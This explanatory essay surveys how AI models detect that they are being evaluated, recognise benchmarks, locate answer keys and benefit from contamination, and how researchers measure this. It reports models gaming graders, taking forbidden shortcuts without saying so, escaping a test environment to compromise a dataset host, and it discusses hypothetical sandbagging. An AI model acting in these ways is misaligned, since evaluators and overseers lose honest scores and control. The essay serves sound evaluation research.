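# How AI models work out which test they are taking, where it comes from and where its answers are kept

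## The parts of a benchmark and what a model can work out about them

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a scoring rule, that people use to compare AI models. Developers quote benchmark scores when they release a model, and governments have begun to rely on them too. A score is informative only if the model got it by doing the tasks. This is harder to ensure with large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because they learn from enormous amounts of text, much of it from the public web, where many benchmarks are also published. Some can also search the web while they take the test.

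In 2026, Anthropic found that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had reached some answers on BrowseComp, a test of web research, in ways nobody intended. The same year, during evaluations on the hacking benchmark ExploitGym, OpenAI's models got out of their test environment and compromised Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets. That incident renewed scrutiny of how AI testing works, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, a trade-press report on a programme at the US standards agency.

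A model may suspect that it is being tested and know nothing more, or it may also know which test it is taking, who wrote it and where the answers are. These are separate pieces of knowledge, each about a different part of the benchmark.

### Tasks, answer key, scorer and harness

*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) defines a benchmark as a combination of datasets and a metric that researchers have taken up as a shared basis for comparing methods. *Inspect*, a free framework for running tests from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), comes with a very small example. Its dataset is a table with two columns, "input" and "target". In one row, the input is a short story in which Hannah moves a sweater from a bucket to a pantry, followed by a question about where she will look for it. The target is "pantry". The input column holds the tasks, and the target column is the answer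 key, meaning the stored correct answers or, in other benchmarks, reference solutions. Because both are in one table, anyone who opens the file for the questions also gets the answers.

The scorer decides whether an attempt passes. It can be a program, another model or a person, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, the scorer is a set of tests, and a repair passes if the tests that failed before now succeed and the others still do. Scorers wrongly pass some attempts and wrongly fail others. On a flight-booking task, the scorer failed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 even though the model had found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better.

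The harness is the software that gives a model its tasks and tools during a test and records what it does. It matters most for agents, which are models that work through many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the agent reasons about what to do next, acts, observes the result and reasons again. A web agent's actions are mostly searches, which return a ranked list of addresses with short snippets, and visits, which open one of those pages. The reasoning the agent writes before or between actions is called its chain of thought, and people can usually read it.

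A benchmark also comes with a paper and a code repository. The paper explains who made the benchmark, from what material and why, and often includes sample tasks. The repository, commonly on GitHub, holds the scorer and harness. The tasks and often the answer key are on a dataset host, typically Hugging Face. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that measures how well models spot tests, has its code on GitHub and its data on Hugging Face. Reuel and colleagues count open code and data among good practices, because other researchers cannot reproduce or criticise a result without them.

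Some answer keys are harder to find than others. Wang and colleagues point out that questions and labels may be stored in different places, and that some benchmark makers hide the labels. Other test sets never leave the evaluator's machines. NIST (2026), for example, runs models on unseen data in a closed environment. By contrast, *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent (2026)* notes that BrowseComp's questions and answers increasingly appear in papers, leaderboards and logs. Sometimes the solution is on the machine where the agent works. NIST describes agents on SWE-bench Verified that looked through a project's version history and found information about the later state of the code.

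### Five steps

We can divide what a model can work out about its test, and what it can do with that knowledge, into five steps. "Belief" here means only that the model writes or acts as if something is true or likely.

1. Evaluation awareness: "this is a test." The model takes the interaction for a test and not for real use. It need not have any idea which test.
2. Benchmark recognition: "this is benchmark X." The model identifies the particular benchmark, by name or by a description that fits no other. "A benchmark-style question" falls short of this, and a wrong name shows only the step before.
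3. Provenance inference: "Y made X from material Z." The model works out who made the test or what its makers built it from. Either half is enough.
4. Location inference: "the answers are at W." The model works out where the test's files, answers or scorer are, whether on a public website or in a folder on the machine in front of it.
5. Acting on any of these. The model does something during the test that it would not have done without the belief.

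A model can take one step without taking the next. It can name a benchmark and know nothing about its authors, or know where the answers are and leave them alone. The steps are numbered by how specific the knowledge is, and they can happen in a different order. An agent that comes across a folder named "solutions" has made a location inference without recognising any benchmark. Another agent may recognise the benchmark and search for its files before it knows where the answers are, then learn their location from the search results.

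Suppose someone gives a browsing agent this question: "A ferry captain who played cornet in a town band wrote a pamphlet against a new harbour wall. The wall's engineer had a brother who kept bees on an island with a lighthouse. In which year did the pamphlet's printer move to new premises?" The answer is 1911. The question comes from GazetteQA, a fictional benchmark that a fictional library group wrote from old provincial newspapers. The group put the questions and answers in one file on a dataset host.

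Real benchmarks contain questions much like the ferry question. *LakeQA (2026)* describes how people wrote BrowseComp's 1,266 questions. They started with a known fact and added conditions until only that fact fitted. They checked that up to five simple searches did not reveal the answer, and made a question harder if another person could solve it within ten minutes. *K-BrowseComp (2026)*, a Korean counterpart, uses some questions where several independent conditions must all hold and others where one finding leads to the next. The ferry question combines both patterns. A person who wanted to know about the printer would presumably name the pamphlet.

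| Step | Reasoning that would show it | Action that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation awareness | "Nobody needs to know this. It looks like a test question." | Nothing distinctive |
| Benchmark recognition | "This is probably an item from GazetteQA." | A search for "GazetteQA" |
| Provenance inference | "The library group wrote these from provincial newspapers." | Going straight to that newspaper archive, before any clue leads there |
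| Location inference | "The answers should be in the file on the dataset host." | Opening the dataset's list of files |
| Acting on a belief | "I'll take the year from the answer file." | Downloading the file and submitting "1911" |

### Reading the evidence

The plainest sentence in the table, "this is a test", can mean that the user intends to test the model or that the question comes from something like an exam or a benchmark. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) treats these as separate thoughts. Under its rules, "This looks like a benchmark question" counts only as the second. "This is tricky" and "I need to solve this multiple-choice question" count as neither. A tentative suspicion that the user is testing the model counts as the first unless the model later rejects it.

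In practice, a model can have one of these thoughts without the other. Donnelly and colleagues had a second model apply these rules to the reasoning of Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, on samples of 200 tasks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, 34.5% of the reasoning traces treated the question as test-like and none attributed a testing purpose to the user. On HarmBench, which checks whether models refuse harmful requests, 0.5% treated the question as test-like and 14% attributed a testing purpose to the user. The 34.5% doesn't measure how often the model recognized MMLU, because the test-like label covers both naming the benchmark and remarking that something looks like an exam.

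Researchers can also ask a model whether it is being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study (2026)* distinguishes prompted evaluation awareness, where the model has to say whether an interaction is a test, from unprompted awareness, where the model raises this itself. Li and colleagues, who use prompts, treat the result as an upper bound on the model's ability to recognise tests, assuming that the question does not inflate the score and that the model answers honestly. They distinguish this ability from the propensity to wonder about tests and act on the suspicion. If the agent says, when asked afterwards, that the ferry question looks like a test, that does not establish that it considered this while it searched.

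Silence in the chain of thought is also weak evidence. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that models often took forbidden shortcuts in hacking tests without discussing them in the chain of thought. Claude Opus 4.7, which controls how much reasoning it writes, rarely wrote any for the forbidden action. An agent could likewise download the GazetteQA file without writing down its reason.

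That leaves the model's actions, which are easier to record but harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues flag a search when its results include addresses on dataset hosts, exam sites or pages that carry a benchmark's name, and take this as a sign that the agent is looking for the dataset. I think they infer too much about what the agent believes.

An agent that searches for the ferry question word for word may get a dataset page without looking for one, because the search engine determines the results. A query that contains "GazetteQA" is much better evidence that the agent has identified the benchmark, since the question doesn't contain that name.

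*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates (2026)* counts transcripts in which a model considers locating grading scripts, rubrics or answer keys separately from those in which it actually searches for them. Only the search is an action, and the fifth step also requires that the model acted because of its belief. This is hard to establish. The paper reports that one can rarely say with confidence that a model went against its stated grader because it recognised a test, even when the model reasons about the evaluation at length.

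Such reasoning is often about how the test is graded rather than which test it is. Metagaming is reasoning about how one's output will be graded or overseen, beyond the task itself. Evaluation-objective awareness is a belief, right or wrong, about what a test measures. The agent might decide that the ferry question measures persistence, and that a bare year will score best with the grader, without knowing that GazetteQA exists.

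### Memorised answers, faulty scorers and deliberate failure

An unearned pass is a passing score given even though the model did not do the work the task was meant to measure. The term describes the result and implies nothing about what the model believed.

The simplest way for a model to get an answer is from memory. A test set is supposed to be separate from the training data, according to the definition in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks? (2025)*. But if the GazetteQA file was on the web when a developer collected training text, the model may have learned to follow the ferry question with "1911", much as it learned to complete a proverb. The model doesn't need any belief about a test to do this. The presence of test items, answers or close paraphrases in the training data is called training contamination. The usual precaution is a canary string, a unique piece of text in the benchmark files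 that lets developers filter them out of the training data or detect them later. Reuel and colleagues recommend either such an identifier or encryption of the test items.

Search-time contamination happens later, when the model finds test material on the web while taking the test. This can also happen without the model looking for the test. For example, the agent looks up the beekeeper and reads a forum post that contains the whole question and its answer. If it had gone to the forum because it recognised GazetteQA, it would have read the same post for a different reason. Wang and colleagues grade the exposure by whether the agent retrieves an address that reveals benchmark metadata, retrieves the question or its source passage, or retrieves the question together with its answer.

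A model can exploit a faulty scorer without knowing which benchmark it is taking or where the key is. If GazetteQA's scorer passed any reply that contained the correct year, an agent that listed every year from 1850 to 1950 would pass. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Maia Hamin and Benjamin Edelman of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, NIST's AI testing centre, call this grader gaming. They distinguish it from solution contamination, where the model gets hold of information that gives the solution away. In their centre's internal version of CVE-Bench, a test of breaking into software through known flaws, models sometimes crashed the target server with a flood of traffic or similar attack instead of using the flaw. At least 4.8% of the logs contained a success achieved this way.

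*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models (2026)* found that models that game a task extremely rarely mention being tested. It treats the count as a lower bound, because a model may recognize a test without saying so. Whether the model knew it was being tested hardly matters for the validity of its score. NIST judges cheating by whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent, and does not try to determine what the model understood or should have understood.

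Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is only one way a model may act on a belief about its situation. Li and colleagues also list cheating and, in tests of conduct, behaving well because the model thinks someone is checking or badly because it thinks a simulation has no consequences. A model can do any of these without knowing the benchmark's name. For example, the browsing agent might find the printer's address in a newspaper of 1911, suspect that a high score would lead its developer to restrict it, and reply that it could not determine the year. The scorer would record an ordinary failure, just as it does when a web page does not load.

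## Telling a test from real use

To hold back only in tests, a model has to tell tests from ordinary use. Researchers usually measure this ability by showing the model a transcript and asking whether it came from an evaluation or from deployment (real use). They draw the transcripts from both benchmarks and real users, so they know the right answer for each.

The results depend heavily on how researchers word the question. *Do models know when they are being evaluated?*, the interim report of the first large study of the subject, describes how researchers began in 2025 by trying 162 wordings on 198 samples. Some wordings asked directly whether the conversation was meant to help a user or test the AI. In others, the questioner posed as an auditor looking for synthetic conversations among real ones. A wording that worked well with one model and dataset did not work especially well with another,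 so the researchers averaged the answers. A commenter later tried two of the wordings on prompts from Anthropic's internal use of Claude Code, its coding agent. Asked directly, Claude Sonnet 4 called 94 of 100 prompts real on all three tries. The auditor's question produced far more false alarms.

The team also looked for the clues that models relied on. In chats, multiple-choice options were the strongest sign of a test, while typing errors suggested a real person. In agents' transcripts, placeholder names such as "foo/bar.py" looked artificial, and a user who changed the requirements halfway looked real. Formal instructions to the agent also seemed to be a strong sign of real use, but the team suspected this was a coincidence, because the "real" sessions it had made itself with a coding tool called Aider happened to include them. A model can thus do well at telling tests from real use by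 noticing how researchers assembled their data.

### AUROC

Most studies report their results as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen test gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real conversation, with ties counted as half.

Suppose we ask a model five questions about each of six transcripts, and score each transcript by the share of answers that call it a test. The three tests score 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2, and the three real conversations score 0.4, 0 and 0. Pairing each test with each real conversation makes nine pairs, and the test scores higher in all but one (0.2 against 0.4). This gives an AUROC of 8/9, or about 0.89. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a model that ranks every test above every real conversation gets 1.

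Now suppose the model is more suspicious and every score is 0.2 higher. The order is the same, so the AUROC is still 0.89. But if we classify anything scoring above 0.5 as a test, we now misclassify the real conversation that used to score 0.4. AUROC measures how well a model separates tests from real conversations, not how readily it suspects a test in general. Li and colleagues chose it partly because asking about evaluations may itself make a model suspicious. Using AUROC only helps with this if the question raises the scores of tests and real conversations about equally.

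### The first systematic study

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) was the first paper to systematically measure how well models tell tests from real use. It used 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets, according to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*. The transcripts were split equally among chat tests, real chats, agentic tests and real agent sessions. Nine models judged whether each transcript came from a test, with the question worded five ways. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with an AUROC of 0.83 overall and 0.95 on the agentic transcripts.

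On chats, the best models scored between 0.71 and 0.77, and human reviewers scored 0.81. On agentic transcripts, human reviewers scored a nearly perfect 0.996, so the agentic tests must have differed from the real sessions in some obvious way. This makes Gemini's 0.95 less impressive.

The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* got a very different result with more realistic tests. The researchers took tasks from UK AISI staff's use of Claude Code and reran them in a simulation, where another model played the user and made up the tools' output. They then showed models one real and one simulated session and asked which was more likely to be the evaluation. Most models did worse than chance, and the best, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. The models still found the institute's sabotage scenarios more test-like than real sessions. This may be unavoidable,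 because the scenarios involve high-stakes work that models probably do not yet do in real life.

The models in the 2025 study could often identify a test's purpose. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 84% of cases without a hint that it was looking at an evaluation, and in nearly half of cases when the question was open-ended. Some models named specific benchmarks. But all nine guessed "test" too often, and newer models were no better at avoiding this.

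A tendency to mistake real conversations for tests would matter more in ordinary use, where tests are presumably rare. Suppose a model suspects 80% of tests and 10% of real conversations of being tests, and one conversation in a hundred is a test. Out of 1,000 conversations, it would suspect 8 of the 10 tests and 99 of the 990 real ones. More than nine in ten of its suspicions would be wrong, even though it distinguishes tests from real conversations quite well.

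### EvalDetectBench

Li and colleagues built EvalDetectBench to repeat these measurements on newer models and correct two faults in the method. It has 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. The tests span 29 benchmarks, 13 of which are included in the analysis of how easily models recognise particular benchmarks. For agentic tests, each model judges fresh transcripts of its own work. The largest source of real transcripts is DataClaw, a tool people use to publish their sessions with coding agents.

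The 12 judge models had AUROCs from 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) to 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). Four open models, all from Chinese companies, scored between 0.78 and 0.81. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. OpenAI's models rose from 0.78 for GPT-4.1 to 0.80 for GPT-5.1 and 0.83 for GPT-5.4. Anthropic's rise was larger but is harder to interpret, because it starts with Haiku, a small model, and ends with Opus, a large one.

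The first fault was that Needham and colleagues used the same five questions for every model, having picked them because they worked well and cheaply with GPT-4.1. Li and colleagues started with 20 questions and chose a set for each model. Seventeen of the 20 ask directly about the purpose or setting of the conversation, and the other three ask indirectly, for example whether a subtly wrong answer would be likely to harm anyone in the real world. The researchers tried all 21,699 combinations of up to five questions on a fifth of the transcripts and kept the one with the highest AUROC. A question about who benefits from the conversation was in the best set for five of the six leading models, but was no better than chance with GPT-5.4. Choosing questions this way did not raise the AUROC for three of the six models, and raised it by up to 0.08 for the others.

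The other fault was in the real transcripts, most of which contain replies written by another AI model. Li and colleagues had six models each produce replies in real coding conversations, and then had all six judge the results. The conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 looked the most real to every judge, with an average suspicion score of 0.41, against 0.53 for GPT models and 0.60 for Gemini models. The model that wrote the replies accounted for 11.25% of the variance in the scores. It should have accounted for none, since all of the conversations came from real use. A judge can therefore seem better at spotting tests because the researchers' sample of real use contains many conversations with Claude.

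To check whether the cause was that Claude's users ask for different things, the researchers cut each conversation down to the first request and first reply, then replaced the reply with one from the judge. The writer's share of the variance fell from 2.8% to 1.0%, so the replies were mostly responsible. Without Claude's replies, the requests from Claude's users looked the most test-like.

The best remedy is to use real transcripts from the judge's own family of models. Where there are too few of these, Li and colleagues adjust the scores. They group real transcripts by the family of the model that wrote them and by whether they are chats or agent sessions. Within each group, they express a score as a distance from the group's average, measured in standard deviations, and convert this to the scale of the judge's own family. They then mix a little of the result into the original score:

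corrected score = 0.9 × original score + 0.1 × adjusted score

This adjustment, which applies only to real conversations, added another 0.03 to 0.07 to the AUROCs of the six leading models. The range of 0.76 to 0.89 excludes that gain, part of which may come from breaking ties. If a model answers "evaluation" to every question about a real conversation, the conversation scores 1.0 and ties with many of the tests. If the adjustment lowers that score to 0.98, each of those ties counts as a full point toward the AUROC instead of half a point.

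Most of the benchmarks were easy to recognise as tests. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro called every transcript from BrowseComp, the web research test, an evaluation, whichever of the chosen questions they were asked. On software tasks from SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.4's answer depended on the question. It always said yes when asked whether the conversation came from a benchmark, but never chose measurement when asked whether the likely motive was to get practical work done or to measure performance.

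The models also weighed the same clue differently. One task asked for a profit-and-loss spreadsheet and mentioned that someone would grade the final message. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro took the mention of grading as decisive evidence of a test, but GPT-5.4 considered the task ordinary business work, reasoning that people review real work too.

### One ability or several

Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, argue that the choice of question does not fully explain such disagreements. They ran several kinds of experiments on 37 open models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. On 500 of the chat transcripts from the 2025 study, 24 of the 37 models did significantly better than chance. The best, Qwen3-14B, reached an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for humans. Within a model family, instruction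 tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, raised AUROC by 0.05 to 0.17. Having ten times as many parameters raised it by only about 0.07, and letting a model reason at length made no reliable difference.

Recognising the style of a test proved separate from recognising its purpose. In ordinary collections the two go together, because tests tend to look like exams and real requests do not. Nayan and colleagues used a set of 5,733 prompts that also includes real requests written like a benchmark and tests written casually. The best AUROC on this set was 0.622. Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.676 on the chats to 0.508, and Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.644 to 0.491. Both had mostly been recognising style, since they were right about more than 90% of the tests that looked like benchmarks but almost none of the real requests that did.

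A model's answers can also differ from what researchers can read from its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. When Nayan and colleagues reworded a set of questions about whether a model is under its developers' oversight, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy fell from 57.5% to 33.8%. A simple classifier they had trained on activations from the original questions still separated the two kinds of question with an AUROC of at least 0.98. The activations still contained the information, though the model no longer used it to answer correctly. However, the classifier's task may have been easy because it had learned from labelled questions in the same set. Probes built without those labels reached an AUROC of at most 0.86.

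Even the mildest paraphrases significantly lowered the accuracy of 13 of 36 models, while some others improved.

The researchers then compared six such measures across models. Only one of the 15 pairs of measures had a significant correlation. Models that were better at spotting tests were less easily swayed by how someone framed a harmful request. There was no significant correlation between spotting tests in chats and recognising their purpose when the style was misleading, or between spotting tests and the strength of the internal signal.

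I find the individual experiments more convincing than these correlations. With about 35 models, a correlation has to be around 0.33 to be statistically significant, so weaker links would go unnoticed. Many of the scores were also close to chance, which leaves little real variation to correlate. But a model that drops to chance when the style of the prompts changes has one ability without the other. This is less certain for the much larger frontier models.

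### Awareness that a model does not write down

All of these experiments ask the model whether it is looking at a test. When researchers don't ask, they mostly use a second model to count the remarks about being tested in the first model's reasoning. Because a model may recognise a test without saying so, the count is a lower bound on how often it does, provided that the second model doesn't count unrelated remarks.

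How often a model mentions being tested can differ widely from how often it identifies a test when asked. UK AISI compared Claude Opus 4.5 with its successor, Opus 4.6, in results that Donnelly and colleagues cite. When asked after the interaction, Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time. The rate of spontaneous mentions fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, which on its own would have suggested that awareness had dropped by almost four fifths.

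UK AISI's earlier case study has a milder example. The pre-release Opus 4.5 raised the possibility that it was being tested in 17.1% of cases when it could reason first, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36.3%. Yet when the researchers asked the models to tell the sabotage tests from real use, Opus was 2 to 3 percentage points more accurate than Sonnet in some settings.

Researchers have tried to find unspoken awareness of being tested in models' activations. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) built a linear probe from 16 pairs of prompts taken from earlier work by Hua and colleagues. One prompt in each pair tells the model that it is talking to a real user, and the other that it is talking to an AI evaluator. The average difference between the activations for the two kinds of prompt gives a direction, and the probe scores any other prompt by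 its position along that direction.

In six open models, the probe separated real chats from questions in an honesty benchmark with an AUROC above 0.7 at the layer that worked best. But at least 93.9% of each model's outputs contained no sign of awareness of being tested, and the probe's score hardly predicted which outputs did. The correlation was always below 0.19, partly because there were so few such outputs to predict. When Heidari and colleagues pushed the activations towards the evaluator's side, the models they tried produced more text about tests, so the probe's direction does seem related to testing. However, the probe could still be responding to the style of the questions, as some of the models in the study of 37 did.

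Checking a probe properly requires cases where a model is known to have recognised a test but did not say so. Donnelly and colleagues tried to create such cases. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on 164,470 invented documents about a family of models that put the sign "§" in their answers whenever they believe someone is evaluating them. They then trained it to stop discussing tests or the sign in its reasoning.

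The resulting model put the sign in 99.7% of its answers to MMLU, the general knowledge test, but described the question as test-like in its reasoning only 17% of the time. In real chats, the sign appeared 14.8% of the time. On HarmBench, whose harmful requests look less like exam questions, it appeared in 5% of answers, but in 94.3% when the researchers told the model in its instructions that this was an evaluation. The researchers also tried ten linear probes and two other kinds of method for reading activations. None reliably predicted when the sign would appear, even though this model relied on conspicuous cues. A model that picks up on subtler cues would presumably be harder to detect.

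Anthropic nevertheless uses internal readings in its own audits. An investigator with tools for reading activations reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 for evaluation awareness in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema complains that the wording makes it unclear how common awareness is. A score of 6 requires a link between the awareness and a concrete choice the model made, so the 43% leaves out transcripts in which the model recognised the test but acted as it would have anyway.

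## What models remember of benchmarks from training

A model can suspect from the style of a prompt that it is being tested, but to name the test it has to know something about that particular benchmark. Unless it can look this up during the test, it must have learned it from its training data. That data may also contain the benchmark's questions and answers, so the model can recognize the test, pass it by recalling answers instead of working them out, or both.

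### How tests get into training data

Some training data contains copies of the test. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of English and French models, traces questions from MMLU to a website in DCLM, a collection of web pages used to train the open model OLMo-2. Golchin and Surdeanu argue in *Time Travel in LLMs* (2023) that developers can fairly easily keep a dataset's official files out of training data but have almost no control over copies elsewhere. For example, Hugging Face hosted copies of two language datasets whose licences forbid it.

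Benchmark questions also reach training data through papers that print samples, code repositories with test files, and forum threads about particular questions. If the paper for GazetteQA, the fictional newspaper benchmark, prints the ferry question and a reader posts the solution on a forum, a developer who blocks the official file will still collect both. A canary string helps only if whoever copies the question also copies the string.

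Other benchmarks consist of text that developers would have collected anyway. The tasks in SWE-bench, the source of SWE-bench Verified, are bugs that people had reported and fixed in 12 public Python projects. A model can learn a fix from the project's later code or release notes, even if its training data contains nothing from the benchmark.

Reworded copies of test questions are harder to find than exact ones. In July 2026 a German research consortium released Soofi S, an open model, and disclosed its training data. One dataset was supposed to teach the model the format of 25 standard tests by rewording their practice questions. The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026) reports that outsiders found the dataset also contained reworded questions, in English and German, from the actual test set of GPQA, a difficult science benchmark. GPQA has no practice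 questions, and its whole test set is labelled "train" by default on Hugging Face. The consortium's software selected data by label, so it included the test questions as practice material.

Nobody noticed during training that GPQA questions had got into the training data. The model's GPQA score rose from 32.3 to 43.4, but this looked no different from its progress on other tests, so we can't tell from the rise how much the leaked questions helped. An audit found that three more tests had got into the training data the same way, though the consortium had not used any of them to evaluate the model. The consortium dropped GPQA and recalculated the overall results for all 16 models in its comparison, which did not change their order.

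### Items, answers and facts about the benchmark

A model trained on such material can retain the test items, the answers, or facts about the benchmark, such as its name, format, host and scoring method.

*Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models* (2024) trained several versions of GPT-2 small, an early language model, to separate the effect of seeing test questions from the effect of seeing their answers. One version learned from ordinary text, another also saw the text of the test questions, and a third saw the questions with the evaluation prompt and the correct answers. A model that had seen only the text of the ferry question would still have to find out who the captain was, but it could skip that step if it had also seen the answer, "1911".

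Facts about a benchmark also come from papers, leaderboards, release announcements and the documentation of harnesses. Many of these pages contain no test items, so a developer who removes every item and answer from the training data may well leave these pages in. *Contamination Report for Multilingual Benchmarks* (2024) describes an early attempt to find contamination in GPT-4, in which researchers had the model fill in dataset cards, the information sheets that accompany datasets. A correctly completed card would show that the model knows about the benchmark, but not that it has read the questions.

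A model can recognise a benchmark from training data about it, even without contamination. Suppose the library group writes a new GazetteQA question after a model's training has ended, and keeps the question and answer private. The model was trained on the group's paper, which explains that GazetteQA asks for dates and hides them behind chains of obscure people in provincial towns. It may correctly name the benchmark and still have to search for the answer.

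### Text overlap

Anyone who has the training data can search it for test questions. The usual method looks for n-grams, runs of n consecutive tokens (the words and pieces of words that a model reads). For GPT-3, OpenAI used runs of up to 13 tokens. For GPT-4, according to *SciLitLLM* (2024), OpenAI searched for three random 50-character pieces of each test question.

If each word counts as one token, the 18-word first sentence of the ferry question contains six runs of 13 tokens. A word-for-word copy matches all six, while the paraphrase "A cornet-playing ferryman published a tract opposing the harbour wall" gives the same clue but matches none. Shorter runs would catch more partial copies but cause more false alarms, since a phrase like "played cornet in a town band" could be in any local history. *Data-Centric Lessons To Improve Speech-Language Pretraining* (2025) searched for runs of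 6 to 13 tokens, at the risk of more false alarms.

Soofi's developers now screen their training data for overlap with their test questions. This should catch verbatim copies, but it is less likely to catch reworded ones, which caused their problem.

Even when test questions do appear in a model's training data, they may make little difference to its score. OpenAI found that 73% of the questions in an American history exam it gave to GPT-4 overlapped with its training data, yet the model did about as well when those questions were left out. The number of contaminated benchmarks is also a poor measure of how much contamination affects scores. A shared database described in *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task* (2024) had 566 entries on 91 datasets, but any overlap above 0% counted as contamination.

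### Asking the model to complete a question

Developers rarely publish their training data, so outsiders have looked for evidence that models were trained on benchmarks in what the models can recite. Golchin and Surdeanu gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the beginning of a benchmark item and asked for the rest. They did this with and without telling the model which dataset the item came from and whether it was in the training or test portion.

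One item came from WNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. GPT-4 received a passage in which a dog chases a cat up a tree, followed by "It waited at the top." When the prompt named WNLI, GPT-4 continued with "The cat waited at the top", exactly as in the dataset. Without the name, it wrote a different, longer sentence about the cat being in the tree. This comparison helps to separate memory from a good guess, because a model that merely understands the sentence should not need the dataset's name to continue it.

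The researchers tested ten items from each portion of a dataset. Their best method used GPT-4 to compare the completions with the originals, and classed the portion as contaminated if at least one completion was an exact match or at least two were near matches. Its results agreed with human experts' judgments in 92% to 100% of cases. The method indicated that GPT-4 had been trained on test items from WNLI and from two datasets of news text, AG News and XSum. The researchers also trained GPT-3.5 on portions of three datasets that had seemed uncontaminated, and the method then found exact matches from all three.

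When a model is given a benchmark's name and asked for an item, an exact copy of an unusual passage is strong evidence that the passage was in its training data. Failure to produce one is much weaker evidence that it wasn't, since a model may have learned an answer without being able to recite the question, or may refuse to recite text that looks copyrighted. This test doesn't measure whether a model can recognise a benchmark, which requires going from the item to the name.

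### The order test

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister et al., 2023) presents a test, with a known rate of false alarms, for whether a model was trained on a benchmark. The test uses the order of the questions in the benchmark's file. If the benchmark's creators shuffled the questions before publishing them, a model that was not trained on the file is no more likely to assign a high probability to the published order than to any other. A model that was trained on the file many times may assign the published order a higher probability, because it may have learned that question 8 comes after question 7.

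The tester needs the model's log probability for a text, which is the logarithm of the probability that the model would produce exactly that text. First, we join the questions in their published order and record the log probability. Then we do the same for m random shuffles and count the number, k, that score higher than the published order. The p-value, meaning the probability of a result at least this extreme if the model had never seen the file, is

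p = (k + 1) / (m + 1)

If two of 99 shuffles score higher than the published order, p is 3/100, or 0.03. If none does, p is 0.01, the lowest value that 99 shuffles can give. A p of one in a billion would take about a billion shuffles.

A second version of the test avoids this drawback. It divides the file into blocks of neighbouring questions and shuffles the questions within each block. For each block, we take the log probability of the published order and subtract the average for the shuffled orders. Suppose five blocks give differences of 2, 3, 1, 4 and 0. The average is 2, so the published order of a block is typically about seven (e²) times as probable as a shuffled one.

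To see whether this could be luck, we divide the average by its standard error. The five differences have a standard deviation of 1.58, so the standard error is 1.58/√5, or 0.71, and the ratio is about 2.8. With five blocks, this gives a p-value of about 0.024. With 50 blocks and the same average and spread, it would be well below one in a billion.

To check the method, Oren and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model from scratch on 20 billion tokens, mostly ordinary text with ten test sets mixed in. The block version detected all seven test sets that appeared at least ten times and none of the three that appeared once. In a further experiment, detection became reliable at about four copies. They also tested five public models, including Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, and found little evidence of widespread contamination. The lowest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral on a set of school science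 questions, which is borderline given that they ran nearly 40 tests.

The false-alarm rate holds only if the published order is arbitrary. If the questions are numbered or near-duplicates are placed together, a model that has never seen the file can still assign one order a higher probability. The method also requires log probabilities for text that the tester supplies, and many companies don't provide them. It tests whether the model was trained on a whole file in order, so it would probably miss scattered forum posts and reworded questions like Soofi's. A very low p-value shows that the model has learned from the file, but not that it has learned the answers or the file's name.

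### Newly written questions

Researchers can also check for memorization without examining the training data, by writing new questions that match the old ones in style and difficulty. If a model does much better on the old questions, memorization is a likely reason. In 2024, Scale AI published GSM1k, a set of new problems written to match GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic problems. Several families of models did worse on the new problems, while the leading models of the time showed little difference.

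The comparison depends on how closely the new questions match the old ones. If the new ones are harder, even a model with no memory of the old ones will do worse on them. A gap in scores could also mean either that the model had read the test or that it had practised on so many similar problems that it did unusually well on that type.

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tests web research with 335 questions that each depend on something published in the 90 days before the benchmark was made. BrowseComp's questions are older. Without search tools, MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of BrowseComp questions correctly in at least one of four attempts, while every model answered fewer than 2% of the new questions. With search, scores were still about 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, although people needed similar effort on both.

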